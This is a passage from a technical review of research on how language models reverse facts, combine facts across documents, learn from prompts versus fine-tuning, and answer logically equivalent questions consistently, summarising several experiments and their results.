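Here η is the size of the step, α and β are the patterns of activity that the two names produce, and gₐ and g_b are the gradients, which point in the directions that increase the loss. The first term moves a as training requires. The second adds part of the movement meant for b, in proportion to the overlap α·β. If the names activated entirely separate units, the overlap and the second term would both be zero.

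To test the first cause, Wang and Sun trained networks to predict the internal representation of the next person instead of the name. Reversal improved greatly, but it was worse in deeper networks and when more people shared a first name or surname, as expected from entanglement. With 20 people sharing each name, the accuracy of deeper networks could fall almost to zero. Adding a memory layer with a separate entry for each full name recovered much of the loss. The memory layer did not help a standard transformer, so inconsistency seems to be the first obstacle.

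The repair relies on the researchers knowing where in the network each concept would appear, and on the memory layer's assumption that every name belongs to one person and every person has one name. Still, the researchers give a good example of what reversal makes possible. From "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", a network can find that 8 equals Z, but to use Z in a later step it must store the fact as "Z equals 8". On large puzzles built from such facts, the repaired network beat o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were given all the facts in their prompts. The repaired network was specialised and the other two were general, so the result is better evidence for the value of reversible memory than for the relative abilities of the systems.

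Models can also learn to reverse relations between named people. Kim and colleagues trained transformers of 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families with ordinary-looking names. For half of the families, they left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was. The networks could work these out from statements about sons and daughters after seeing both directions in the other families.

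The outcome depended on weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights during training and so discourages a network from memorising each fact separately. Every network learned its training data perfectly, but with little weight decay, all of them failed on the missing parents. With more weight decay, some runs still failed and others got nearly everything right, though only their random starting points differed. A next-token model can therefore avoid the reversal curse, but whether it did so here depended partly on chance.

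The successful networks had what Kim and colleagues call a bilinear structure. They describe each relation r by a matrix M_r (a grid of numbers) that gives a score to any pair of people s and o:

score = sᵀ M_r o

The score sᵀ M_r o is high if the relation r holds between the two people, s and o. Swapping the two people is the same as transposing the matrix (exchanging its rows and columns), because sᵀ M_r o = oᵀ M_rᵀ s. A network that stores "husband" in this form doesn't need to store "wife" separately. The researchers fitted such matrices to the activity in the network's middle layers and found that the transposed "husband" matrix picked out wives. Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one that picked out fathers.

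They then edited the networks by training them on one changed fact, replacing a woman's husband with another man. Both successful and unsuccessful networks learned the change, but only the successful ones also tended to name the woman as the new man's wife and the new man as her children's father. Across networks, the accuracy of the fitted matrices accounted for 94% of the variation in how well edits carried over to related facts (R² = 0.939). But the networks largely divided into successes and failures, and a correlation across two groups doesn't show that the structure caused the success. The families were also tidy and artificial, and a shared surname narrowed down the possible answers.

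### Making the missing name something to predict

Other repairs change the training examples or the prediction task. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements that seem to say nothing. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented marriages, using three kinds of question and answer:

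- "The name of Alice's husband is?" "Bob."
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" "Alice."
- "The name of Bob is?" "Bob."

The model then answered "The wife of Bob is?" correctly about half the time, whereas a model trained on the husbands alone almost never did. The researchers' explanation is that training tends to settle on a simple solution. They prove that, in a one-layer transformer, the simplest weights that fit both the marriages and the identity statements also encode the reversed marriages. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband", which it would have to learn in pretraining.

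The result is fragile. Simply adding "The name of Alice is Alice" had no effect, and the best score required repeating the first kind of question six times. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but fell to 10% for three-token names. As in the family experiment, weight decay mattered, and the score dropped when the decay was too weak or too strong. Early in training, the model also learned a shortcut and answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

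Ma and colleagues stress that they never trained on the reversed facts. The training data never states those facts outright, but the second question comes close. It trains the model to answer "Alice" when asked for the wife of Alice's husband, and the first question has already taught it that Alice's husband is Bob. The model still has to combine the two to infer that Bob's wife is Alice, though this is a smaller inference than reversing "Alice's husband is Bob" unaided.

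Masking is a more general way to make a model predict the first name in a sentence. A masked model learns to restore hidden words from the words on both sides. If it sees "Barrington directed Journey" with the first word hidden, it must predict the director from the film. Masked diffusion models generate text this way, starting with every word hidden and filling them in over several steps. They suffer less from the reversal curse than next-token models do.

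Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that masking alone is an incomplete explanation. The training example puts the gap before "Journey", while a reversed question puts it after. Learning to fill the first gap need not help with the second. In a one-layer model, they express the support that a word B gives to filling a gap with A as a product:

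support = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α is how much attention the model pays to B from the position of the gap. In many current models, word position affects α but not Y, so the model uses the same stored link to fill both gaps. Training on the first gap strengthens that link, which also helps the model fill the second as long as it still attends to B.

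In a test on pairs of letters that always appeared in one order, one-layer masked models filled the gap correctly in the opposite order 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length. A next-token model scored 0%. The masked model's score rose to nearly 100% with a position encoding that affects α in a simpler way. With an encoding that also affects the stored link, it fell to 11.5% on the shortest sequences. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, training on facts in one direction steadily raised the probability of the right answer in the other direction, though it stayed below the probability in the trained direction.

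### One fact or two?

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what masking changes inside a model by comparing ordinary next-token training with two forms of masking. The first used a standard masked model, which was BERT-Large for the tests in English. The second used a next-token model, Gemma 3 4B, but placed a copy of the sentence with gaps before the full sentence. The copy might read "(gap) directed Journey", so the model had already read the title when it came to predict "Barrington" in the full sentence.

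The training data contained many other facts in both directions. In the simplest test, which used abstract symbols and small models trained from scratch, the researchers held back the reverse of just 200 facts out of 20,000. Ordinary next-token training still scored close to 0% on the held-back facts, whereas masking did much better:

| Test | Masked model | Next-token model with masking | Masking, but the first item is never hidden |
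|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

BERT and Gemma differ in size and design, so the gap between the first two columns is weak evidence of which form of masking is better. The last column is the most informative. There the models still saw whole sentences and filled gaps, but they never had to predict the first item, which is the answer to the reversed question. These models could not answer the reversed questions at all. Masking therefore helps only if it sometimes makes the model predict the first item from the rest.

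A masked model also failed on questions in the original order because it had never been trained to predict the answer. In this test, the researchers never hid the second item of the training sentences. The model saw "A > B" and used B to predict A, but it scored 0% when it had to complete "A >". Coda-Forno and colleagues note that developers often fine-tune chatbots to predict the answers in a conversation but not the questions, so a chatbot may find it hard to produce a fact that appeared only in the questions.

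The researchers then tested whether the models had stored each fact once, in a form that served both directions. They found that a model's internal activity when answering a forward question was very different from its activity when answering the reverse. They also checked whether a simple classifier could recognise the step from a fact to its reverse, as it might if the model reversed every fact in the same way. In the next-token model, the classifier couldn't distinguish this step from a jump to an unrelated fact. In the masked model, it mostly confused the step with a jump to another fact about the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries. How the models organise those entries is less certain, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of which method groups facts by subject more strongly.

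Another reason for caution is that the researchers measured activity just before the model answered, and the answer was the film in one case and the director in the other. The two patterns of activity would probably be some distance apart even if both answers came from a common store. The researchers also acknowledge that their classifier could only have detected a linear relationship.

This conclusion is compatible with the shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe. They found that the same link from B to A is used whether the gap comes before or after B. Their equation has a different term, Y(B, A), for the link from A to B. Hiding the first item strengthens a different link from hiding the second, which is what separate entries would look like. This also explains why the score falls to zero when the first item is never hidden.

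### When does a repaired score count as generalisation?

If a developer adds a reversed copy of every sentence to the training data, a model can answer reversed questions because it was trained on the answers. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model generalises from one direction to the other.

Masking is harder to classify. It trains the model to predict A from B, so the model doesn't derive one direction from the other, but the training sentence and the test question use different words. A model might learn "femp are more dangerous than glon" with the first word hidden, and then have to complete "glon are less dangerous than". To do so, it must have learned from other sentences how "more" and "less" are related. Coda-Forno and colleagues checked that the models weren't merely associating the two nonsense words by asking them to complete "glon are more dangerous than". Association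 would have led to "femp", but the models never gave that answer. The researchers concede that the behaviour could be called latent learning (the flexible use of knowledge acquired for another purpose), however the model stores the knowledge. The letter pairs of Jeon and colleagues had no such control, because they involved no relation that could be stated wrongly. The authors also leave open how models learn what a reversed relation means.

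The family experiment makes a stronger case because the successful networks had never had to predict the missing parents of the test families, so they must have applied a pattern learned from other families. The edits also test whether a model stores a marriage as one fact or as two separate entries, which a high score on reversed questions can't show. If it stores two entries, changing one should leave the other as it was, and its answers about who is married to whom would contradict each other. Both answers should change together if it stores one fact, and Kim and colleagues saw this in their small networks. They have not verified that large pretrained models contain the same structure, and they doubt that such models store all their knowledge in a single form.

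## Why do models infer more from facts in the prompt than from facts learned in training?

Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt but not one it had learned in fine-tuning. The comparison was uneven, because the prompt contained little besides the statement to be reversed, whereas fine-tuning had covered thousands of sentences. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts in both ways, either by fine-tuning it on a set of documents or by putting those documents in its prompt. The second method, called in-context learning, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues also tested inferences that combine several facts.

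### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

The researchers scored the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to several possible answers. On the celebrities from the reversal curse experiment, it nearly always gave the right name the highest probability when the whole training set was in the prompt. After fine-tuning it almost never did, although a random choice among the four names would be right a quarter of the time. The training set included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model gave those names higher probabilities whatever the description. Its score therefore reflects a bias towards names it had been trained to produce after a description, as well as a failure to reverse.

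Putting the facts in the prompt helped less with comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the words themselves were a problem. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model's score with the facts in the prompt also dropped considerably.

Another dataset contained 69 syllogisms, each made of two statements. One syllogism was "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test question mentioned only yomp and troff, and the model had to choose among six statements: all, some or no troff are yomp, and all, some or no yomp are troff. Every troff is a glon and every glon is a yomp, so all troff are yomp. It doesn't follow that all yomp are troff, since some yomp might not be glon.

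After fine-tuning alone, the model beat chance on the syllogisms, but it did much better when the statements were in its prompt. It could beat chance without using logic, because a model that associates troff with glon and glon with yomp may find "All troff are yomp" likely from those associations alone. Relying on association gives wrong answers for most other kinds of syllogism. For example, some teachers are parents and some parents are teenagers, but it doesn't follow that some teachers are teenagers.

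### A hierarchy in nonsense words

The largest test used a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with real-world properties and relations. The researchers replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". They wrote 2,200 training documents, mostly in the style of short encyclopaedia articles. The model had to recognise facts in new wording, reverse them, and combine them. For example, it should conclude that gruds are rony from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony". Each wrong answer was true of something else in the hierarchy, so the model couldn't rule it out just because the words never appeared together.

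The model again did better with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin. It did better even though the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt for the largest datasets, because many documents repeated the same facts and the model coped less well with longer prompts. With fine-tuning alone, the model also beat chance on reversals, probably because other facts in the hierarchy pointed to the same answers.

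To remove other clues, the researchers included some categories for which the training documents gave only one fact, the larger category each belonged to. If a model learns only that gruds are abmes, it must infer everything else about gruds from what it knows about abmes. This was very hard for the fine-tuned model, and putting the documents in the prompt barely helped. The ordinary syllogism questions required much the same inferences, which suggests that other clues in the documents had helped the model answer them correctly.

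The advantage of the prompt also depends on the model. On some questions, including the syllogisms, a smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the documents in its prompt than after being fine-tuned on them. The researchers tested only these two models, both from 2024.

### Does training on inferences teach a model to infer?

If a model can draw conclusions from text in its prompt, it can write those conclusions down, and developers can add them to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In one, a model rephrased and reversed each sentence separately. In the other, it read the whole training set and wrote out what followed from one document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original documents and the new text raised scores on every dataset. The fine-tuned model answered the celebrity questions almost as well as it had with the facts in its prompt,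 and it did better on many of the hierarchy questions.

The method worked best when the researchers split the documents into single sentences. If a document states a fact in three ways, a model that has just read the first version can easily predict the other two, so training on them changes the weights very little.

The added text mostly seems to store the results of inference. The inference happens when a model writes a reversed sentence with the original in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model then only has to remember that sentence. Lampinen and colleagues similarly describe the gain as making information hidden in the data easier to access. If the added text taught reversal as a skill, it should also help with facts that appear in only one order, but Berglund and colleagues found no such benefit when they included other facts in both orders.

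An exploratory experiment by Lampinen and colleagues is also some evidence against a general skill. They invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on differentiation, and fine-tuned the model on a few examples. With eight examples, a note saying what kinds of function the expression contained helped more when it came before each answer than after it. One explanation is that the note helps as a short chain of thought when the model writes it at test time, and doesn't improve what the model learns in training.

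Storing results may be enough for a developer who can predict what users will ask. But 2,000 facts form almost two million pairs, and although most pairs imply nothing new, somebody has to find the ones that do. It would be much more useful if models could combine stored facts when needed.

### Two facts from separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this ability with invented couples in *The Two-Hop Curse*. A model might learn from one document that Russ's spouse is Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the model where Russ's spouse was born. To answer, it has to make two "hops", from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing. The question doesn't name Hay, who is the bridge between the two facts.

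The researchers created 693 such sets of facts and 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 of the sets, they gave the models plenty of practice at the task by training them on both the separate facts and the two-step question, answered with and without a chain of thought. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the separate facts and kept the two-step questions for the test.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four models learned the separate facts and answered most of the new two-step questions correctly when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability of the right city, which was about the same as for a city taken from another question.

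When both facts were in the same document, in logical order, Llama 3 did answer some of the questions without written steps. This may not have been two-step inference, however. Russ and Showing now appeared close together, so the model could have learned a direct link between them, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 3 also had some success without fine-tuning when the facts were in the prompt, mixed with the facts about ten other couples. It could look up both facts in the text, so it didn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

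Balesni and colleagues also tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on real facts that each model had learned. Without a chain of thought, the models got every question wrong in more than half of the categories. They did better in the others, but success with real facts is hard to interpret because the answer may have appeared in the pretraining data. A document about John Lennon, for example, may well say both that he performed "Imagine" and that he was married to Yoko Ono.

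### When one of the facts is real

The original paper concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine facts in this way without writing out the steps. A later revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, is more cautious because of a new experiment. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about invented people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked it who created her favourite language. The model had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala.

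Without a chain of thought, Llama 3 correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required combining an invented fact with a real one. It recalled the invented facts almost perfectly but answered only about 65% of the questions about the real ones correctly, so it combined the two in roughly a third of the cases where that was possible. Hassan-Virtanen is an invented person, so no document could have connected her to Odersky, and the result is good evidence that a model can take two reasoning steps without writing them down. The researchers could not explain why the model succeeded when one fact was real but failed completely when both were invented.

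They hypothesise that the model fails because the internal activity that makes it write a name may not be the activity that lets it look up facts about that person. A model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to produce the name Hay as an answer, but to find Hay's birthplace, it has to use Hay as the starting point for another search. Wang and Sun gave a similar explanation for the reversal curse. A chain of thought avoids the problem, because once the model has written "Hay", it reads the name like any other word in the context.

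Timing could also matter, because a transformer processes its input through a fixed sequence of layers and must identify Hay before it reaches the layers that store her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tried to ensure this order by training the two kinds of fact into different layers, but accuracy without written steps stayed at chance. They also trained the model to represent the bridge partway through its layers, which it learned to do for the training examples but not for new couples.

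### Producing a name and reading it

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found more direct evidence for this mismatch. The models learned a changed fact about a person, for example that she is now a citizen of Japan, and then had to name the head of state of her country. They already knew who Japan's head of state was in most cases, and after fine-tuning they could nearly always state the person's new citizenship. Shi asked 213 such questions without a chain of thought and compared the results with the same questions about the original, unchanged facts:

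| Model | Original facts | Changed fact, ordinary fine-tuning | Changed fact, Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

Doubling the size of the Qwen2.5 model helped only a little. When the 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models were wrong, they often answered with the bridge, for example naming Japan instead of its head of state.

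To find where the process failed, Shi replaced the fine-tuned model's internal activity at the point where the question refers to the person's country with the activity that the original model produces when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on one form of the questions from at most 28% to about 55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one did not have this effect. The model could therefore take the second step if the first one produced the country in a usable form.

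Shi's training method tries to produce that form directly. Alongside ordinary fine-tuning, it reduces this quantity:

mismatch = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the activity of the model being trained when it reads a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and e is the original model's activity when it reads "Japan". The mismatch is zero if h and e are identical. In the layer where Qwen2.5-7B finishes using this information, the typical mismatch was 0.70 before training and 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning. The model had learned to write "Japan", but its internal representation of the person's country had moved slightly further from the original model's representation of "Japan". Shi's method reduced the mismatch to 0.16.

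This method does not seem to work by turning the phrase into a synonym for "Japan", which would do the first step in advance. In three quarters of the questions, the wording that referred to the country had not appeared in training, and the model did as well on those as on the rest. Shi also tried training the model to match the activity that makes it write "Japan", and accuracy was then lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

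The scores are somewhat generous, because Shi asked each question in two forms and accepted a correct answer to either. Under a stricter rule that rejected answers that also named the bridge or the old answer, the new method scored 45% to 53% on the three smaller models, compared with 30% to 37% for the original facts. The new method still did better, but the models missed about half of the questions. All of them are small by the standards of 2026, so we can infer little from these figures about the largest systems.

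The experiment also tested CaKE, an existing method that adds practice questions about each changed fact to the training text. Another language model writes these questions. On Shi's 213 questions, CaKE did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. It helped only with questions whose answers were already in its training text. This supports the view that training on written inferences mainly teaches a model the results of those inferences.

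Shi's explanation fits the Scala experiment, where the bridge was something the model knew well from pretraining. On a version of that test, the method raised Llama 3's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real thing directly. Shi did not test a bridge such as Hay, whom the model knows only from fine-tuning, so it is less clear whether the method would help in that case.

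Two other papers study how models learn the second step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models combine facts reliably when the second step follows the pattern of their training data, and always fail when it doesn't. When they fail, the lower layers represent the bridge correctly, but the upper layers have mostly learned to turn that representation straight into an answer. This may explain why practice on 450 couples didn't help Balesni and colleagues' models with the other 243. The facts about Hay's birthplace had appeared only as answers to direct questions, never as the second step of a longer one.

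*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds training examples that map each bridge to itself, like "The name of Bob is Bob" in Ma and colleagues' work on reversal. Without these examples, a network can learn the two kinds of fact using unrelated internal features. After training on the examples, the networks combined facts they had not seen together. The experiments used artificial data, and the paper reports signs that large models often rely on memorised shortcuts.

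### When the prompt only implies the facts

Models don't always combine facts given in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on arguments such as "Socrates is human. All humans are mortal. Therefore, Socrates is mortal." The models could complete these, but tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained irrelevant premises. The researchers then trained a small three-layer transformer on similar problems. It also guessed for a long time, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to 100%. A transformer can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant premises, but ordinary training doesn't always teach it to.

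Models have more trouble when the prompt implies a structure without stating it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed 16 or 25 unrelated words in a hidden grid. The prompt listed the words along a long walk through the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. After enough text, the models' internal activity reflected the layout, and words that were close in the grid produced similar activity.

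The models often couldn't use this map. Four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family plus OLMo 2, reliably continued the walk when they had to do so immediately. They struggled when the walk was in a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though only a few formatting tokens came in between. The internal map was about equally accurate in both cases.

In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then up to ten examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down the grid. If "river" was two squares above "lamp", an example would pair "river" with "lamp". The model then had to apply the rule to another word. The open models reached about 40% accuracy on the smaller grid. For a rule that moved only one square, naming a random neighbour would give 33%. Several models did far better, sometimes above 75%, when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. The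 models could mostly learn the rule but could not apply it to a map they had to infer.

Writing out their reasoning helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only in part. They did better than the open models when the words formed a line, though their accuracy collapsed on grids. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect when the prompt described the grid explicitly. These models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that a model benefits from having information in its prompt mainly when the text states it outright. The same may apply to the categories that Lampinen and colleagues held back, where the model had to find and connect facts across many documents. But the model may also have struggled because the sample of documents in its prompt left out some of the facts it needed.

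### When fine-tuning does better

Models also sometimes learn a pattern better from fine-tuning than from examples in a prompt. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 could identify the unnamed city after fine-tuning but not from examples in its prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods more systematically, using artificial languages in which a grammar determined which strings of symbols were valid. The researchers gave 18 open models the same strings, all valid and without instructions, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt.

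They tested whether a model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with one symbol added, removed or changed. They did this instead of comparing the probabilities of valid strings directly, because fine-tuning and a long prompt affect those probabilities in different ways. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one. A model that can't tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

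After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. The number of strings explains some of this gap, but most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when both methods used the same number. A few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, scored almost as well from the prompt alone as after fine-tuning.

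Ghosh and colleagues found that keeping the grammar but using tokens that models had rarely seen in pretraining hurt learning from the prompt more than it hurt fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had seen something similar when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. Fine-tuning can make the symbols more familiar, but a model reading a prompt has to rely on what it learned about them in earlier training.

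These results are consistent with the advantage of the prompt for reversals and syllogisms, where the prompt stated the relevant facts and the model had to draw a conclusion from them. In the artificial languages, the model had to infer the rules from examples, and more examples gave fine-tuning more chances to adjust the weights. But fine-tuning and prompting performed about equally when Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on related languages with altered rules, and both did well only on the language closest to the one the model had learned.

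## Do models answer logically equivalent questions the same way?

Tests of logical consistency ask a model for the same judgement in several forms. They either put every fact the model needs in the prompt or use very familiar facts, such as that cats are mammals. When the prompt supplies the facts, the model doesn't have to recall them, so a wrong answer is easier to attribute to its reasoning.

### What logic requires of the answers

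Most of these tests use one or more of the following relations:

| Relation | First question | Second question | Required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is the shop open? | Is it false that the shop is open? | Opposite |
| Double negation | Is the shop open? | Is it false that the shop is not open? | The same |
| Contraposition | Does every guest have a ticket? | Is everyone without a ticket a non-guest? | The same |
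| Conjunction | Is the shop open? Is the café open? | Are the shop and the café both open? | "Yes" to the second only if both first answers are "yes" |
| Paraphrase | Is the shop open? | Is the shop open for business? | The same |

A model that gets every question right is also consistent, but a model can be consistent and get every question wrong. Some researchers measure only whether answers agree, while others require every answer to be right, so two "consistency" scores may measure different things.

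### Five versions of one question

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called CRTBench from 350 families of five questions. Each family has a base question and four rewritten versions. One base question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The other versions make these changes:

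- Contraposition turns the rule into "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining".
- Double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- Negation asks "Is the ground not wet?", and the right answer becomes "no".
- A mild rewording, which Gu and Chen call passive voice, asks "Is the ground made wet?"

Seven categories, including syllogisms, nested negation and quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), contain 50 families each. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if all five answers are correct, so their score measures correctness as well as agreement.

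The last column below gives the share of families each model would get entirely right if the rewritten questions were no harder than the base question and errors were independent. It is the model's base accuracy raised to the fifth power. Gu and Chen do not make this comparison.

| Model | Base question right | All five right | Expected from base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% |
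| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 85.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini falls far below the expected figure. Dependence between errors can't explain the gap, because if the model got 1.1% of every version wrong and no two errors fell in the same family, 94.5% of families would still have no errors. The rewriting itself must therefore cause errors. The same is true of GPT-5.4 without reasoning, though the gap is much smaller.

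The other five rows are above the expected figure, probably because errors cluster in the same families. These models do contradict themselves. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got the base question right and at least one other version wrong in about 8% of families. But the models' totals alone don't show that rewriting made the questions harder. Gu and Chen stress that every model scored lower on families than on base questions, but no model could have scored higher, because a family can't be consistent unless its base question is right.

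### Which changes cause trouble

The next table gives the percentage of families in which a model answered both the base question and the rewritten one correctly:

| Change | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high effort | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | 72.4 | 94.5 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| Double negation | 84.6 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 95.4 | 98.0 |
| Negation | 94.6 | 94.0 | 98.6 | 92.3 | 99.1 |
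| Mild rewording | 98.7 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Quantifier rewriting | 90.0 | 70.0 | 91.7 | 78.3 | 90.0 |

All five also scored 100% on De Morgan's laws (for example, "not both A and B" means the same as "not A or not B").

GPT-5.4-mini's performance drops most on contraposition and barely changes with mild rewording, so its errors come mainly from changes in logical form. The model may recognise that a contrapositive is equivalent to the original rule and still make mistakes, because the two call for different inferences. In the rain example, the original rule gives the answer in one step. With the rewritten rule, the model has to suppose that the ground is dry, conclude that it is not raining, and notice that this contradicts the prompt.

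Asking for a chain of thought made almost no difference. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 60.3% to 61.7% of families, which is not a statistically significant change, and GPT-5.4's score stayed at 86.6% with or without high reasoning effort.

Reasoning effort mattered much more. The high setting raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4%, even though its accuracy on base questions fell. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% at both settings because large changes in different categories offset each other. Its share of consistent families rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, but fell from 92% to 20% on quantifiers. Without the quantifier category, high effort would have raised its total from 85.7% to 97.7%.

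### The 119 abstentions

At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions on quantifiers. Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong, and these made up almost all of the model's errors on those questions. Without reasoning, it gave that answer five times. Gu and Chen interpret the increase as excessive caution.

Alternatively, the model may have applied a stricter logic than the benchmark did. In modern logic, "All unicorns have horns" means only that there are no unicorns without horns. This is true even if there are no unicorns, so it doesn't follow that some unicorns have horns. Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, assumes that the classes under discussion have members, so "some" does follow from "all".

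Models differ in which syllogisms they accept. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 forms that traditional logic accepts, nine of which modern logic rejects. GPT-5 accepted every argument in the 15 undisputed forms and rejected every argument in the other nine, even when the classes had real members. OpenAI's o3 did almost the same. The older GPT-4o accepted most of the disputed arguments (the English scores imply more than 80%). Training a model to reason at length also brought its answers closer to modern logic. Qwen3-8B agreed with modern logic on about 70% of English arguments about non-empty classes, and its reasoning version agreed on 98%.

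If CRTBench contains questions that infer "some" from "all", the correct answer to them in modern logic is "Cannot be determined", and the benchmark is wrong. Gu and Chen print none of the quantifier questions and plan to release the data only when the paper is accepted, so we don't yet know whether it contains such questions.

The abstentions partly support this explanation. If GPT-5.4 abstained because of a problem with the inference itself, it should have abstained about equally often on every version of a question. It did abstain at similar rates on the base questions (24 of 50), the negated ones (26) and those with rewritten quantifiers (26). But it abstained on 38 of the double negations and, by subtraction, only five of the contrapositives, so the wording must also have mattered, unless those versions asked for different inferences.

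### How good is the benchmark?

Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates and checked them by hand but did not measure whether independent reviewers agreed. Questions from one template resemble each other, so a single awkward phrase can cause a model to fail many families. Gu and Chen also used only one template for the ordinary prompt.

Some labels for the changes are imprecise. In one family, the base question asks whether a mammal is necessarily a dog, and the "negated" version asks whether we can rule out that it is a dog. The answer to both is "no", and the second question is not the negation of the first. In the nested negation category, the "contrapositive" of "Is it true that cats are mammals?" asks whether someone who claimed the opposite would be incorrect. The expected answers are right in both cases, but the scores for a single label combine several kinds of rewriting.

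Negative questions are also ambiguous in ordinary English. Someone asked "Is the ground not wet?" might reply "Yes, it is". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that such questions can lead a model to agree with the questioner, so it also uses pairs such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that". Some apparent failures of logic in CRTBench may be conversational responses to a leading question.

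### Harder questions and more kinds of rewriting

CRTBench's base questions are very easy. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) started with three benchmarks of harder logic problems, on which their six models scored between 65% and 74%. They translated each problem into formal logic, applied one of 20 rules that preserve the correct answer, and had a language model turn the result back into English. When asked to reason step by step, the models gave different answers to the original and rewritten versions in 21% to 29% of 3,091 pairs.

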